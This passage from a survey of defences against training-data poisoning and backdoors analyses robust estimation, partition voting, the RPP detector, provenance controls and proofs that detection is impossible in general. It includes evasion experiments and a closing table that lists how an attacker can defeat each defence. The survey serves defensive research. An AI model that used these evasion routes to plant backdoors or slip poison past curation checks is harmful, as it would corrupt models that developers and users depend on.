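With 10,000 features and 3% poison, the average can shift by 0.03 × √10,000, or 3 standard deviations. More data doesn't help if the share of poison stays the same. Replacing the average with the median of each feature doesn't help either. If the poison is one standard deviation above the centre in every feature, each median moves by only 0.039 standard deviations, but over 10,000 features this adds up to a distance of 3.9.

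Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, found an efficient way to expose such poison by looking at the data as a whole. A small share of the data can move the average a long way only if it lies far out in some direction, and this increases the variance in that direction. If all the poison lies at distance a from the clean average, the variance along that line rises from 1 to

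(1 − s) + s(1 − s)a².

With s = 3% and a = 100, the variance is about 292, even though every poisoned example is at an ordinary distance from the centre. If the defender accepts a variance of at most 2, a can't exceed about 6, and the poison can move the average by only 0.18 standard deviations. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features. Spreading the poison out along the line would raise the variance further.

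The method repeats a simple procedure.

1. The defender removes examples that are obviously too far away.
2. The defender finds the direction in which the remaining data varies most.
3. If the variance there is about what clean data would have, the defender stops and uses the average.
4. Otherwise, the defender removes the examples that lie furthest out in that direction and goes back to step 2.

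*Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) gives guarantees for a filter of this kind. If the filter removes nothing, the poison can't have moved the average much. If it does remove examples, then with a suitable threshold it removes on average at least as many poisoned ones as clean ones. According to *Designing Differentially Private Estimators in High Dimensions* (2020), for data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the remaining error is at most a constant times s√(ln(1/s)), where s is the poisoned fraction. With 3% poison, s√(ln(1/s)) is about 0.06.

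The guarantees depend on clean data having limited spread. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that every method needs some assumption about the clean data. Suppose 3% of a retailer's customers account for most of its sales. An attacker who can replace 3% of the records can erase those customers, and the defender cannot recover the true average from the records that remain. Even for well-behaved data, some error remains no matter how much data the defender collects, much as in Kearns and Li's limit for malicious errors.

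The method also needs a lot of data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) puts the requirement at roughly d/s² examples if the defender already knows how the clean features vary together, where d is the number of features and s is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If the defender has to estimate that variation as well, the requirement rises to roughly d²/s². With 10,000 features and 3% poison, the two requirements are about 11 million and 110 billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The film reviews have almost 90,000 features and only 25,000 training examples, so this theory offers them little protection. Koh and colleagues still saw plenty of room to make this family of defences more practical.

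An accurate average may also be the wrong goal. A backdoor can work with so little poison that the average hardly moves. Features of real data also vary by very different amounts, so an attacker can choose a direction in which clean data already varies a lot.

### Limiting how many examples the attacker controls

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) make no assumption about what clean or poisoned data looks like. They divide the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

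Suppose 11 models look at a road sign, and 8 vote for "stop" while 3 vote for "speed limit". If an attacker's example changes one vote, the count becomes 7 to 4, and a second makes it 6 to 5. The attacker needs a third to change the verdict. In general, the verdict is safe against

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

added or removed examples, apart from a small correction for ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the altered version may appear in another.

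The guarantee also applies when the data may already contain poison. If the models vote 8 to 3, removing any two examples would not have changed the verdict, so the defender only needs to know that at most two are poisoned, not which ones. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not have fooled models trained without the poison.

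This lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples against which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and safe.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
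| German road signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 45% | None |

Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas Han and colleagues tested SAGE against attacks that used 500 images. With k models, the guarantee covers at most k/2 changes. To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, a language-model developer would need about 500 models that all agree, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

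Voting loses less accuracy under a more restrictive assumption about the attacker. If the attacker can only change labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without using their labels. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half of the test images were safe against 392 changed labels. The assumption fails if the attacker alters the images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by training several models on each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task requires at least n clean examples, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. If that is right, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn from as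 few examples as possible, and better voting schemes may add little.

### A certificate for detecting poison

Voting limits the effect of poison without identifying the poisoned examples. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first certified detector of poisoned training examples for backdoor attacks. The detector assumes that when random noise is added to images, a model that has learned the backdoor will still assign the poisoned ones to the attacker's class, while its predictions for clean images will change more.

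1. The defender briefly trains a model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. The defender adds noise to each image and records the largest change in the predicted probability of any class. The score is the average over three attempts.
3. The defender scores 100 trusted clean images in the same way and sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score.
4. The defender flags every image in the suspect data that scores at or below the threshold.

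The certificate promises detection if the trigger's size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, is at least

σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's class for the poisoned image. The chance that the noisy image without the trigger gets that class is at most q, and the poisoned image's score is at most ζ. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class.

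This certificate proves less than it appears to, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The defender can't observe ζ, so Lin and colleagues estimate it by the detection threshold. But detection only means that the score is no higher than the threshold, so using the threshold as the upper limit assumes what the certificate is supposed to guarantee.

On four image collections, with triggers of size 0.8 or more and varying degrees of class imbalance, RPP found 84.5–100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1–31% of the clean ones. The ranking argument allows only about 6% false positives. Random variation in a set of 100 trusted images would explain a few extra percentage points, but not 25. A possible reason for the excess is that the model has trained on the suspect images but not the trusted ones. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on,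 which would make clean training images look suspiciously stable.

RPP's main practical advantage is with unbalanced data. Lin and colleagues tested ten backdoor attacks on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was larger than the other nine. When the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, RPP detected 87–97% of the poisoned samples. At 100 times the size, it detected 52–100%, while Confusion Training detected none for seven of the ten attacks and at most 22% for the rest.

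Lin and colleagues also tried two ways to evade the detector. In the first, the attacker used a weaker trigger and compensated by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP found 99.7% of the poison when the classes were balanced, but only 46.5% when the imbalance was 200 to 1. In the second, a fifth of the poisoned images combined a noisy trigger with their original labels, and detection ranged from 90% to 60%. The study excludes attackers who use several triggers or target classes, or who can tamper with the trusted images.

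### Controlling where data comes from

Partition voting needs a limit on the number of poisoned examples, and no algorithm can determine that limit for the defender. A developer can try to enforce one by controlling who contributes. If each source may supply at most m examples and an attack needs 250, the attacker has to control at least 250/m sources. This is a serious obstacle if every contributor must prove their identity, but a minor one if anyone can open accounts for free.

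The strictest version accepts data only from chosen suppliers. If they are all honest and nobody has broken into their systems, the data contains no poison of any kind. The defender now relies on an assumption about people and computer security instead of one about the data. Technical checks can support part of that assumption. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a file is the same one the supplier published, but not that it was clean when published.

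Provenance controls are hard to combine with web-scale training. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how developers assemble large image datasets automatically from unvetted sources. One such dataset, LAION-5B, contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Checking each pair for one second would take one person about 1.6 million hours, or some 800 working years.

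The training set for DINOv2, an image model, combines curated pictures with similar ones from the web, for a total of 142 million images from a pool of 1.2 billion. Selecting by similarity restricts what the images look like but not who made them, so an attacker can publish images that resemble the curated ones. Gupta and Passerone propose a detector trained to classify examples of three attacks, which again assumes that future attacks will resemble known ones.

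Provenance matters even more for finished models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks just like an honestly trained one to anyone without a secret key. This attacker controls the training, so the result doesn't show that an attacker who can only add data could do the same.

### Why some assumption is necessary

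In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats, which produced plausible, correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats. Models trained on these photographs tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added.

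A backdoor doesn't require an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding about deer antlers. A detector that removed every feature with such an effect would also remove much of what the model is supposed to learn. Whether the hats are poison depends on why they are in the data, which the pictures don't show.

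Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim that triggers and natural features are indistinguishable with an argument and examples, not a general proof. Their proofs concern their own detector, which assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

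Under this assumption, and if a simple linear formula predicts the effect of each training example accurately enough, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. But finding that solution exactly is impractical, so Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, triggers had cut the models' accuracy to 11–76%, and the defence restored it to 83–85%. Each test required training 100,000 models. In one test, the assumption failed at first because there were so many poisoned examples that one more made almost no difference. Training on smaller random subsets fixed this.

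They also found that every existing defence they examined makes an assumption about the attack. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate group in a network's internal features, some that the trigger is small, and one that poison doesn't help the model with clean examples. To be accurate as well as safe, partition voting has to assume that everything the models need to learn is common enough in the clean data to appear in most of the parts. Many useful features are too rare for that.

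In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a general theorem about a detector that receives a training set, equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and must decide which it is. The detector may know the distribution of clean data perfectly, but it doesn't know how the attacker generates poison. The distributions of clean and poisoned examples must be at least 1 − β apart in total variation distance, where 1 means they don't overlap. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss in every case.

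A finite example shows why this can happen. Suppose clean examples are random numbers from one to a trillion. The attacker secretly picks a billion of these numbers and draws all the examples from them. The two distributions are 0.999 apart, but the poisoned data looks like any other list of random numbers until one of them appears twice. In general, to guarantee an error rate of at most α with X possible examples, the detector needs at least about

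√(βX · ln(1/(2α)))

training examples. For the trillion numbers and an error rate of 10%, that is about 40,000. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, Pichler and colleagues calculate a number with more than 3,600 digits.

They also prove that detection is possible when each example can take few enough values. With ten possible values, 3% poison and the same β, their formula implies that about 300,000 training examples are enough for an error rate of 10%.

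The negative theorem rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work against every attack on every kind of data. But it concerns the worst case over all distributions, and real photographs are nothing like random numbers. It also doesn't require the poison to work, because the attacker only has to generate examples from a different distribution, and a model trained on them might behave normally. Pichler and colleagues do construct one attack that changes a classifier and stays hidden, but it targets a detector that looks at the data along a single line, and the attacker knows which line. Whether an attacker can hide effective poison among realistic data from every detector remains open, and so does how much a defender has to know about clean data to prevent it.

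A defender must therefore choose which assumptions to rely on. The table shows what an attacker must do to violate each one.

| Defence | Main assumption | How an attacker can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised detector | Future poison resembles labelled poison | Change the property that the detector measures |
| Distance filter | Harmful poison lies unusually far from its class | Put the poison at an ordinary distance, all in one direction |
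| Trusted clean set | The set is clean and represents all legitimate data | Get poison into the set, or make poison that resembles it |
| Robust estimation | Clean data has limited spread, and poison does harm by moving the average | Use a direction in which clean data varies widely, or do harm without moving the average |
| Partition voting | The attacker controls fewer examples than the margin of the vote allows | Plant more examples |
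| Partition voting against changed labels | The attacker changes only labels | Alter the images |
| RPP | Predictions for poisoned images are unusually stable under noise | Use a weaker trigger and more poison, or leave some triggered images with their original labels |
| Search for a separate group in a network's features | The network represents poisoned and clean examples differently | Include triggered examples with correct labels, as in Adap-Blend |
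| Search for a small trigger | The trigger changes little of the image | Use a larger but natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Search for examples that don't help with clean data | Poison and clean data teach the model different things | Use suitable clean-label poison |
| Search for the strongest feature | The trigger affects the model more than any natural feature | Use a weaker trigger, or so much poison that one more example makes no difference |
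| Provenance control | Approved sources are honest and secure | Break into a source, become one, or open many accounts |
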